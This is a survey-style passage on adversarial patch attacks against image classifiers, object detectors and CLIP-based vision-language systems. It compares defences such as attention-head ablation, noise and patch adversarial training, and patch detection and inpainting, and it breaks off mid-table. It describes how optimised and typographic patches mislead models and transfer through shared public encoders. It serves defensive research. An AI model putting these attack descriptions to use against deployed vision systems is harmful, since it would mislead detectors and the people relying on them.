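Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how the written word reaches CLIP's answer. They trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to name the object and one to name the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, until the classifier could name the word with more than 99% accuracy.

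The rise followed a few attention heads that concentrate on text. To find them, the researchers wrote words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head the score

T = Σ_x ( Σ_{t in text} a_t / Σ_{all t} a_t )

where a_t is the attention weight that the class token gives to image token t in photograph x. The words took up the two lowest rows of tokens. On a 14×14 grid that is a seventh of the image, so a head with no preference for text would add about 0.14 per photograph. Some heads in the later layers scored far above the average.

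The defence then works as follows:

1. Rank all heads by T.
2. Take the next head and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
3. If accuracy on images with misleading words doesn't improve, switch the head back on and skip it.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

The method switches off at most 10.1% of the heads and needs no further training. Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention weights of these heads directly. Shifting the class token's attention from the image to itself weakened the attack, and shifting it towards the image strengthened the attack. This is direct evidence that the heads carry the written word into the answer, and it is stronger evidence than the attention maps in most work on optimised patches.

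These ViT-L accuracies, in percent, compare the method with Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token to put before the class name. The first three datasets contain real photographs with misleading words, and the last two contain ordinary images.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Food-101 | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 90.5 | 36.4 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 89.8 | 32.9 |
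| Dyslexify | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 89.3 | 34.6 |

Neither defence is best in every case, and both leave many errors. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, written words lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3 points.

The defence protects only the class token. Models such as LLaVA also use the image tokens, which still contain the word, so they may benefit less. Hufe and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence, and argue that such a test isn't feasible because nobody can compute gradients for a written word. But an attacker could try different words, fonts and positions without gradients, or optimise the pixels of the note. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone might design images to draw more attention from the text-reading heads.

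### Optimised patches against CLIP

CLIP is also vulnerable to patches made of optimised pixels. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) made universal patches on three CLIP models and found that, on one of them, a patch severely disordered the features of CIFAR-10 images. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, the infrared paper, OpenAI's CLIP recognised people with 96% to 99.5% confidence. With the patch, it labelled them as zebras, giraffes, an elephant and a frisbee, in one case with 92.7% confidence.

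The patch also harms systems built on the encoder. LLaVA's score for describing the infrared images fell from 68.0 to 52.8 with the patch, while three other attack patterns lowered it only to between 61.1 and 63.9. Even a patch that rarely transfers between networks can be dangerous here, because many products share the same public encoder. An attacker who downloads that encoder can compute gradients through a large part of each of those products.

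These results show that caption training doesn't prevent patch attacks, but they don't show whether it makes them easier. Testing that would require running the same white-box patch attack on a CLIP encoder and a supervised encoder with the same architecture and the same kind of classifier.

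## Does training against small whole-image noise also protect against patches?

Training on faint noise gives a network some protection against patches, but much less than against the noise itself. When Croce and Hein searched for the most damaging place to put a 16×16 patch, networks trained this way kept 14.5% to 21.9% robust accuracy, compared with 0% to 4% for ordinary networks. The patch still fooled the noise-trained networks on more than two thirds of the images they had classified correctly.

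### How the training works

Whole-image adversarial training is Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem with the attacker restricted to faint noise, on ImageNet usually at most 4/255 per colour value. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start with no noise or random noise, and compute how the loss depends on each colour value.
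2. Change every value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any change larger than 4/255 back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 if the budget allows, then update the weights so that the network classifies the noisy image correctly.

With a step of 2/255, a value that the gradient always pushes upwards has risen by 2/255 after one step and 4/255 after two, and then stays there. Each extra step slows training, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) notes that ImageNet recipes use only one to three. A single step can be too few, because a network may learn to resist that one-step attack and nothing stronger. Croce and Hein had this problem with two of their networks and solved it by adding steps.

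### Why the protection might carry over

A patch can change a colour value by up to 255/255, about 64 times the limit used in training, so there is no obvious reason for the protection to carry over. But the patch changes far fewer values. Consider a very simple classifier that multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight w_i and adds up the results. The most that each attack can change its score is

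noise: (4/255) × Σ |w_i| over the whole image

patch: Σ |w_i| over the patch

If all the weights are the same size, the noise can shift the score by 1.57% of the total weight. A 16×16 patch can shift it by only 0.51%, because that is its share of the image. A classifier of this kind that withstands the noise also withstands the patch.

Real networks are more sensitive to some regions than to others, though, and the attacker can choose where to put the patch. In the simple classifier, a region with a little over three times the average weight would make the patch as harmful as the noise. This training also uses only small changes, and a real network can respond to large changes in ways that small ones don't reveal.

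An early test found that the protection is limited. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained face recognition networks on noise, then attacked them by digitally adding adversarial eyeglass frames to photographs of ten people. The frames covered 6.5% of the image. The most robust networks, trained on noise of up to 8/255, still fell below 40% accuracy under a strong attack. Gradually raising the noise limit to 32/255 improved accuracy on clean photographs but made the networks much less robust to the glasses.

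They also put adversarial stickers on 40 images of stop signs. Most of the noise-trained networks did at best slightly better than an ordinary one, and the best stayed below 50% accuracy under the stronger attacks. The researchers considered whether the networks had failed to learn to resist noise or whether noise was the wrong preparation for these attacks. The networks were much more robust to the noise they had trained on, which supports the second explanation.

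### Seven noise-trained networks

Croce and Hein (2022) covered more architectures and used ImageNet. They took four noise-trained networks from earlier work and trained three more. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 images. The scattered-pixel attack can change any 100 pixels to any colour, and the frame attack can change a two-pixel-wide border, which is about 3.5% of the image.

| Noise-trained model | Clean | Noise, 4/255 | 16×16 patch | 100 scattered pixels | Frame |
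|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 14.5 | 5.7 | 19.7 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2 | 38.2 | 16.4 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 | 35.6 | 21.4 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 | 41.7 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9 | 36.7 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9 | 44.0 | 17.1 | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 18.7 |

Three of these architectures also have results without adversarial training. Under the same patch attack, DeiT-S kept 0.0%, XCiT-S 4.1% and ResNet-50 1.2%. Training on noise therefore added about 21, 15 and 13 points, and DeiT-S went from the least to the most robust of the three.

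Models that are more robust to noise aren't reliably more robust to patches. The modified ResNet-50 borrows ConvNeXt's first layer and single-channel filters. These changes raised its accuracy over the retrained ResNet-50's by 7.3 points under noise, but by only 0.8 points under the patch. The 0.8-point gain is smaller than the 1.8-point difference between the two unmodified ResNet-50s, so it could easily come from chance or small differences in training. DeiT-S did worst of the seven models under noise but second best under the patch.

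The ranking also changes between attacks that alter only part of the image. ConvNeXt-T was the most robust to the patch and the least robust to the frame. One possible reason is that the attacker can move the patch onto the object, but the frame has to stay at the edge of the image.

DeiT-S's lead over the first ResNet-50 is too large to be chance, but it may not come from the architecture. Bai and colleagues trained both networks, but used CutMix and other strong augmentations only for DeiT-S. However, ConvNeXt-T, which was trained without heavy augmentation, did just as well as DeiT-S, so CutMix can't be essential.

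A finer search over positions would probably lower all these accuracies under patch attack. Croce and Hein tried 365 positions, but a 16×16 patch can go in 43,681 positions in a 224×224 image. For the first ResNet-50, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, combining the positions on and off the token grid lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points compared with using only the more damaging of the two sets.

### Patches work best on the object

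Noise training also changes where a patch does the most damage. Croce and Hein optimised a patch for 100 steps at each position and mapped the resulting loss. In the noise-trained networks, the loss was highest where the patch covered features typical of the object's class, so the map resembled an outline of what the network relies on. The maps of ordinary networks lacked this pattern. The noise-trained DeiT-S was also no longer especially vulnerable to patches aligned with its tokens.

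This makes sense if noise training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns that people can't see. An attacker can then do less with a patch on the background and has to interfere with the object itself. However, some of the remaining errors may come from the patch hiding an important part of the object. Testing a plain grey patch in the same positions would show how many, but Croce and Hein's results don't include that control.

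The attention maps changed in a similar way. In the last layer of the ordinary DeiT-S, the heads' maps were mostly sparse and alike, while in the noise-trained version different heads attended to different parts of the object. An ordinary XCiT-S had strong activations at seemingly random positions, but a noise-trained one did not. These changes may make it harder for a patch to attract the network's attention, but no experiment here tests that directly.

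### The cost in clean accuracy

Noise-trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained three sizes of XCiT with and without noise. Noise training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 80.4% to 72.3% for the small model, from 81.7% to 74.0% for the medium one, and from 82.7% to 73.8% for the large one.

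Whether noise training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 76% on clean images and 1.2% under the patch. The first noise-trained ResNet-50 in the table has 68.2% and 14.5%. If these figures held in use, the noise-trained network would be more accurate overall only if more than about 37% of images carried a patch. A lower rate might justify the training in a system where errors under attack are especially harmful, but 14.5% accuracy is still very low for such a system.

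### The recipe problem

The strong augmentation that works best in ordinary transformer training can make adversarial training fail. When Bai and colleagues used it to train DeiT-S on images with adversarial noise, the model reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step noise attack. They concluded that images that were blended, distorted and attacked all at once were too hard to learn from. When they increased the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

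Removing the strong augmentation and using a ResNet's optimiser also made training stable, but clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with strong augmentation, but the transformer's activation function helped. ResNets normally use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a sharp corner, while DeiT uses GELU, a smooth version. Switching to GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four noise attacks, from 26.4% to 35.5%, the same as DeiT-S.

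Debenedetti and colleagues found that transformers could do better with light augmentation if the rest of the recipe changed too. They added three changes one after another to the training of XCiT-S, with these results under AutoAttack:

| Recipe for XCiT-S | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 28.7% |
| Noise limit raised gradually over ten epochs | 29.4% |
| Only crops, flips and colour changes | 38.8% |
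| Ten times as much weight decay | 41.8% |

Weight decay keeps the network's weights small. Dropping the strong augmentation helped most, adding 9.4 points. Their DeiT-S didn't collapse with the usual recipe, possibly because they raised the learning rate more slowly at the start. It still did better with the light recipe (37.9% instead of 32.7%).

Strong augmentation can still help if the network has already learned to classify clean images. Singh and colleagues started from fully trained ordinary networks, which let them use strong augmentation from the first epoch. This raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under noise from 41.6% to 46.5%. For ViT-S it made no real difference after 50 epochs (39.1% and 39.2%), but extending training to 300 epochs raised accuracy to 44.0%. The best amount of augmentation therefore depends on where training starts and how long it lasts.

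Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, also recommend starting from a trained network. On two small datasets, they found that CutMix and Mixup helped, RandAugment hurt, and ViT-B and DeiT-S learned nothing unless the size of each gradient was capped. In the early epochs, they removed the noise from randomly chosen tokens. This leaves noise in only part of the image, as in a patch attack, but the noise is still faint.

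Researchers developed these recipes to resist noise, and only some of the resulting models have patch results:

| Recipe | Best small or medium-sized example under noise | Result under a searched patch |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, augmentation phased in | DeiT-S, 35.5% | 21.4% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, light augmentation | XCiT-M, 45.2% | 18.7%, for XCiT-S only |
| Croce and Hein, light augmentation from a trained network | ConvNeXt-T, 46.2% | 21.9% |
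| Mo and colleagues, CutMix and Mixup from a trained network | Not comparable (small datasets) | Not tested |
| Singh and colleagues, strong augmentation from a trained network | ConvNeXt-S, 52.4% | Not in the main tests |

Croce and Hein ran all three patch tests. The XCiT-S they used comes from Debenedetti's master's thesis and appears to be the same model as the one in the later paper.

Singh and colleagues' largest ConvNeXt reached 56.3% accuracy under noise, about ten points more than any network in the patch tests. A straight line fitted to the seven networks in Croce and Hein's table would predict only about 22% for it under the patch. This estimate is rough because there are so few networks and their results are so scattered, but it suggests that further progress against noise may bring little progress against patches.

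Singh and colleagues also tested their networks on two other kinds of noise. One limits the sum of all changes (the l1 norm) instead of the largest change, so an attacker can concentrate the changes in a few pixels, more like a patch. Replacing ConvNeXt-T's first layer with two small convolutional layers raised accuracy under l1 noise from 8.8% to 18.6%, while accuracy under the usual noise hardly changed (37.1% and 37.6%). But l1 results can't replace a patch test either. In Croce and Hein's experiments, XCiT-S scored 22.2% under l1 noise and ConvNeXt-T only 9.2%, yet ConvNeXt-T did better under the patch.

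## What does training on patches themselves achieve?

Training on adversarial patches makes a network much more robust to patches than training on faint noise does, at least on small images and simple tasks. The gain shrinks when the attacker uses a larger patch or optimises it for longer, and in one study of a detector it almost disappeared against new patches.

In its basic form, patch adversarial training works as follows:

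1. Take a batch of training images and choose a position for the patch in each one.
2. Fill the patch with random pixels, then change them over several gradient steps to raise the network's loss.
3. Update the weights so that the network classifies the patched images correctly, usually along with some clean ones.
4. Take the next batch and make new patches, because the old ones were optimised against weights that have now changed.

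Steps 1 and 2 add a lot of computation to training. Noise training on ImageNet needs only one to three gradient steps per image, but a patch can change each pixel much more than noise can, and most of the methods below use 5 to 50 steps. Searching for a position can take far more steps. Trying every fifth pixel across and down a 224×224 image as the patch's corner would give about 2,000 positions. Optimising a patch for 50 steps at each one would take 100,000 gradient steps per image in every epoch.

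### Finding the position with a grey rectangle

Wu and colleagues, who had found noise training inadequate against adversarial eyeglasses and stop-sign stickers, avoided most of this computation by choosing the patch's location before optimising its pixels. Their rectangular occlusion attack slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find where it raises the loss most, then optimises the pixels only there, for 30 or 50 steps.

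The search still takes about 2,000 runs of the network per image, so they also tried a shortcut. It computes one gradient for the clean image and gives each possible rectangle R the score

S(R) = Σ_{i in R} (∂L/∂x_i)²

where L is the loss and x_i is a colour value inside the rectangle. A high score means that small changes there affect the loss strongly. The grey rectangle then has to visit only the 30 positions with the highest scores.

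Wu and colleagues trained a face recognition network for ten people on rectangles covering about 10% of the image, and a traffic sign network on rectangles covering about 5%. They attacked both with universal patches of different sizes that aimed for a chosen class. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Task and training | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
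| Faces, ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Faces, noise | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Faces, 100×50 rectangles | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Faces, 70×70 rectangles | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| Signs, ordinary | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Signs, noise | 96.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| Signs, 7×7 rectangles | 94.7 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

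The face network was still about 97% accurate with patches one and a half times as large as those in training, but its accuracy collapsed when the patch covered a quarter of the image. Some of that collapse may have occurred because the patch hid the face. The sign network's accuracy declined more gradually.

Training on single rectangles also protected the network against other shapes, in a stop-sign attack that uses several small stickers at once. After 1,000 attack steps, an ordinary network recognised 25% of the stop signs and the best noise-trained network 42.5%. The rectangle-trained network recognised 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the gradient shortcut. There were only 40 test signs, so those last two results differ by just two or three signs.

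Clean accuracy on all the traffic signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and to 95.8% with the shortcut. The face network's clean accuracy did not fall.

### Patches that move during optimisation

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) points out that Wu and colleagues had tested this kind of training only on universal patches, which are weaker than patches made for a single image. Rao and colleagues trained and tested on image-specific patches, and let each patch move while they optimised it.

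After every gradient step, the attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. If any shift raises the loss, the patch moves in the direction that raises it most. This takes four extra runs of the network per step. A variant that needs less computation tries only one random direction.

They trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The images were 32×32 pixels and the patches 8×8, or 6.25% of the image. Patches had to stay outside the central 10×10 pixels so that they couldn't hide the object. Half the images in each batch had no patch, and each training patch was optimized for 25 gradient steps.

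The next table shows accuracy in percent. The attacker could move the patch in all four directions and had 33 attempts per image, each with 100 or 1,000 steps.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Random pixels, random position | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Optimised, fixed position | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
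| Optimised, random position | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Optimised, one direction tried | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| Optimised, four directions tried | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

Training on patches of random pixels is only data augmentation, and it gave no useful protection on CIFAR-10 and little on GTSRB. Training with the patch in a fixed position leaves a network vulnerable to patches elsewhere. The GTSRB network trained with the patch near the top left corner had 97.0% accuracy when the attacker used that position, but 6.1% when the attacker could move the patch. Testing only the training position would have made this network look almost immune.

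The patch-trained networks lost no clean accuracy, except for 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 when the patch position was fixed. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images. The protected centre and the clean half of each batch may also have helped. Wu and colleagues' sign network had no protected centre and lost more clean accuracy.

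Robustness was much less secure than clean accuracy. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues varied the number of attack steps, with three attempts per image and patches at random positions. These are the robust accuracies in percent:

| Patches in training | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 45.3 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
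| Optimised, random position | 83.6 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 42.8 |

With 100 steps, four times as many as in training, the second network still looked robust. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy was down by nearly half from the 100-step level and still falling steeply. So the 54.9% in the previous table is probably too high as well.

### Is it worth searching for the position?

The comparison above favours the position search because the searching methods had more computing time. Trying four directions takes five runs of the network per step, or 125 over 25 steps, whereas a patch that stays at a random position takes only 25.

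When Rao and colleagues gave every method 50 runs, random positions did best on CIFAR-10, with 64.3% robust accuracy against the attack that tries all four directions. The full search reached only 43.5%, because 50 runs allowed just ten gradient steps. Even with 125 runs, it reached only 54.9%. On CIFAR-10, it was therefore better to use the computing time to optimize the patch's pixels than its position.

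On GTSRB, the version that tries one random direction did best with equal computing time, at 89.6%, compared with 80.0% for random positions and 76.8% for the full search. A small search can therefore help, but the results on both datasets give no reason to use the full search when computing time is limited.

### Why one stored patch isn't enough

Making a strong universal patch from scratch for each training batch would be impractical. A patch that has to work on thousands of images takes many more steps to optimise than a patch for a single image, and every change to the network's weights makes it slightly out of date.

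One solution is to keep a single patch and improve it a little with every batch. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, found that the network then learns to resist that patch and little else. Their alternative keeps a pool of patches, each with its own target class. Training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64 images, works as follows:

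1. Create 1,000 patches by shrinking training photographs, and give each patch a target class and a fixed step size.
2. For each training image, draw five patches from the pool, try each at a random position, and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
3. Improve that patch for five gradient steps towards its target class.
4. Update the network's weights on the image with the improved patch.
5. Move the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one, and return it to the pool.

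The last step follows the rule

Ξ_new = (1 − σ) Ξ + σ ξ

Each update moves the stored patch Ξ a fraction σ = 0.25 of the way toward the improved patch ξ. For example, if a stored pixel is 0.40 and the improved pixel is 0.60, the new stored value is 0.45. The stored patch becomes a good starting point for many images instead of fitting only the latest one. This is a simple form of meta-learning, which here means learning a starting point from which a few steps give a good result.

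Varying the target class keeps the patches from all exploiting the same weakness. Varying the step size also helps, because large steps explore new patterns and small steps refine existing ones.

Metzen and colleagues attacked the trained networks with newly optimised universal patches of 24×24 pixels, about 14% of the image. They ran 2,500 steps per attack and tried many settings. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy across four kinds of attack, two of which have their own columns. All figures are in percent, averaged over five training runs:

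| Training | Clean | Attack starts from random pixels | Attack starts from a photograph | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| New patch for every image | 57 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| One stored patch | 49 | 41 | 9 | 9 |
| Pool of 1,000, from photographs | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 |
| Pool of 1,000, from random pixels | 58 | 56 | 32 | 23 |

The network trained with one stored patch, which began as random pixels, had 41% accuracy against attacks that began the same way, but only 9% against attacks that began with part of a photograph. With a pool of patches that began as random pixels, the worst accuracy was still only 23%, so the starting point of the training patches matters as well as their number.

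The poor result of 6% for making a new patch for every image is evidence against training on weak image-specific patches, not against image-specific training in general. Metzen and colleagues gave this method only five gradient steps, with a random step size between 0.0001 and 0.1. Two thirds of the step sizes were below 0.01, so most of the training patches changed by less than 5% of the colour range and remained close to random noise. Rao and colleagues, in contrast, used image-specific training to raise accuracy against a universal patch on CIFAR-10 from 25.2% to 90.9%.

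Under Croce and colleagues' query attack, which doesn't use gradients, the pool-trained network had 56.9% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for training with one stored patch and 4.8% for ordinary training. Misleading gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the pool-trained network's robustness. Training with the pool also did better than the other methods at every patch size below 40×40 pixels (39% of the image).

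Training took about two days on one graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. Making a new patch for every image was almost as slow, so the pool added only about an hour of this. The result applies only to universal patches.

Metzen and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 to find traffic lights, using a pool of ten patches. The patches covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. An attack lowered an ordinary detector's mAP from 41% to 9%, mostly by causing false detections. After training with the pool, mAP under attack was 35%, or 38% if the pool's patches began as pieces of photographs, and clean mAP stayed at 41%. Reducing both the pool size and the number of gradient steps to one lowered mAP under attack to 17%.

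### Familiar patches and new ones

Detectors make the training harder because one image can contain many objects, each a possible place for a patch. Lee and colleagues tried to make patches more cheaply in advance instead of during training. Their method, incremental patch generation (IPG), works with about 550 randomly drawn photographs at a time:

1. Optimise a patch on the sample for 200 epochs and save it.
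2. Draw a new sample and reset the learning rate.
3. Continue from the saved patch to make the next one.

The usual method took 49.4 hours to make one patch for YOLOv5 from all available images. IPG made 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or one every 4.5 hours. IPG's patches had a slightly lower average success rate, 60.0% compared with 66.9% for the usual method.

Lee and colleagues pasted 50 such patches into COCO photographs and trained YOLOv5 on an equal mix of patched and clean images. Clean mAP, averaged over strict and loose overlap thresholds, hardly changed (47.0% and 46.8%). The attack's success rate fell from 62.1% to 16.2% for the patches used in training. But when they made new patches against the trained detector, the success rate was 58.8%, only about 3 points below the original rate.

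Lee and colleagues describe the second result as a significant improvement in the model's inherent robustness, but a 3-point gain doesn't support that. The results for familiar patches are also suspicious, because the trained detector's mAP was 75.5% with those patches in the image, far above its 46.8% on clean images. The test may have included photographs from training, or the detector may have learned that a patch marks an object.

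Training on a fixed set of patches seems to teach a detector to recognise those particular patches. Generating new patches during training helps, but an attacker can then make new patches against the trained detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes several rounds of alternating attack and retraining on YOLOv10. Later patches did more damage than first-round patches, and later detectors were more robust than earlier ones, but none was fully robust to the next round's patches.

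### Combining patches with faint noise

*PBCAT* (patch-based composite adversarial training) makes its patches during training and adds faint noise to the rest of the image. The training image is

x′ = x + M ⊙ δ_p + δ_g

Here δ_p is the change inside the patches, at most 64/255 per colour value, and δ_g is noise over the whole image, at most 4/255. The mask M determines where the patches go. Training begins with a backbone that has already learned to resist noise, and each round works as follows:

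1. Give each object a patch with a probability of 50%, placed at random around the middle of its box.
2. Divide each patch into 64 small squares and keep the half with the largest gradients.
3. Run the image through the detector once, and use the same backward pass to update both the weights and the attack.
4. Reuse the images until the detector has seen them eight times, strengthening the patches and the noise each time.

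The random position keeps the detector from using the patch to locate the box. For an object with a square box, the full patch covers 16% of the box and the selected squares cover 8%.

Updating the weights and the attack together saves most of the computation. According to the paper's estimate, Rao and colleagues' method would need 1,250 passes per weight update for an image with ten objects, assuming 25 steps and four directions, while PBCAT needs one. The estimate treats every object separately, so it probably exaggerates the difference. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for noise training.

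The researchers tested Faster R-CNN on finding people. One attack was Thys and colleagues' patch, and the other two covered a computer-generated person's clothing with a repeating adversarial pattern or with camouflage. The attacker had full access to every detector. The table shows average precision in percent:

| Training | Clean photographs | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
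| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | – | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | – | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone was no better than ordinary training, even against patches, which is surprising given the results for classifiers. The training patches may have been too weak, because their colour values could change by only a quarter of the full range and they received one gradient step per update. Still, adding them to noise training raised average precision under the patch attack by about 17 points.

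Choosing the most sensitive squares made the largest difference against the clothing attacks. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the training patches' width lowered average precision under the patch attack from 78.3% to 63.4%. The researchers suspect that such large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

Naturalistic patches, which resemble ordinary pictures, did little damage to the trained detector. Its average precision was 86.3%, compared with 54.4% for the ordinary detector. But the researchers made these patches using an ordinary Faster R-CNN, so they tested only whether the attack transferred to the trained detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and concluded that naturalistic patches are difficult to defend against because of their data distribution,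 not their high frequencies (fine, rapidly changing detail). Training on noisy-looking patches may therefore not protect against naturalistic ones.

### Does the gain depend on the architecture?

*PBCAT* also reports results for the one-stage FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. The table shows average precision in percent under two attacks. The first is again Thys and colleagues' patch on people, and the second puts a small optimised patch on every object in COCO photographs.

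| Detector | Patch on people: ordinary | Noise | PBCAT | Patch on every object: ordinary | Noise | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 | 18.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |

Against the patch on people, PBCAT added 54 points for DN-DETR, 40 for Faster R-CNN and only 4 for FCOS. DN-DETR gained the most partly because it started lowest, and its final score was almost the same as FCOS's. Against patches on every object, nearly all of the improvement in FCOS and DN-DETR came from noise training, and PBCAT added about one point.

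These differences may not come from the architecture. The researchers used smaller patches for FCOS and DN-DETR than for Faster R-CNN and limited the changes to 32/255 instead of 64/255, so Faster R-CNN's larger gain over noise training in the second test could reflect stronger training patches. The researchers left out YOLO detectors because no noise-trained backbones were available.

There is even less to compare for classifiers, because Wu et al., Rao et al. and Metzen et al. all trained convolutional networks, on images or tasks much simpler than ImageNet. Their results can't show whether patch training would close the gap between a ResNet and a plain vision transformer. Testing that would require training both on the same patches with the same recipe, then attacking each with new patches at positions chosen for that network.

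## Do methods that find and remove patches protect every model?

No removal method protects every model against every patch. The best ones undo most of the damage from ready-made patches on nearly every detector tested, but they are often less effective when a patch looks like an ordinary picture or when the attacker designs it to get past the defence.

These methods don't change the network's weights. Most clean the image before the network processes it, so a developer can add them to a model that is already trained. Each must locate the patch, then cover, blur or repaint it.

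### Three ways to find a patch

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for disorder, which they measure as entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value i. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0, and a window in which 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8. In their measurements, patches had about 30% more entropy on average than pieces of ordinary photographs. The defence works as follows:

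1. Slide a window across the image and compute the entropy at each position.
2. Keep the positions where entropy is well above the average for clean images, with a threshold that adjusts to each image.
3. Discard scattered spots, which mostly come from edges, and use a small network to complete the rest into the likely shape of a patch.
4. Repaint that shape from the border inwards, using weighted averages of the surrounding pixels.

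On ImageNet, Brown and colleagues' patch lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.3%, and Jedi brought it back to 64.3%. With a YOLO detector, Jedi's results depended heavily on the scene. On indoor images, Jedi raised average precision from 39.6% to 88.2%, close to the 91.5% without a patch. On outdoor INRIA photographs, average precision rose only from 12.2% to 28.0%, against 53.2% without a patch. Busy outdoor backgrounds have high entropy, as patches do, which probably makes the patch harder to pick out.

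*Segment and Complete* (2021) learns from examples instead:

1. Train a segmenter, a network that marks each pixel as patch or background.
2. Train it further on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool.
3. Expand its output into a complete patch shape.
4. Remove everything inside that shape.

The third step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the segmenter's mask differs from the true one in no more than a certain number of pixels. But the segmenter isn't guaranteed to be that accurate, so this doesn't prove that the detector's answer will be right.

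Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, wanted a method that needs no examples of patches. They assume that a patch has little to do with its surroundings and that its image quality differs from the rest of the photograph:

1. Measure how much information each window shares with its neighbours.
2. Compress the image again at several quality levels and record how much each pixel changes. Pixels from a different source tend to change by a different amount.
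3. Average the two maps, keep the highest fifth of the values and remove isolated spots.
4. Outline every region in the image with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.
5. Paint a region black if more than half of it lies in the marked area.

The quantity in step 1 is the mutual information, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B), which measures how much knowing window B reduces uncertainty about window A.

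### The same defence on different detectors

On INRIA, Jing and colleagues tested all three methods and Local Gradients Smoothing, the 2018 method that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The table shows mAP in percent. The printable patch is from Thys and colleagues, and the rows for natural-looking patches show averages over six patches. Without a patch, every detector scored about 96%.

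| Detector and patch | No defence | Gradient smoothing | Segment and Complete | Jedi | PAD |
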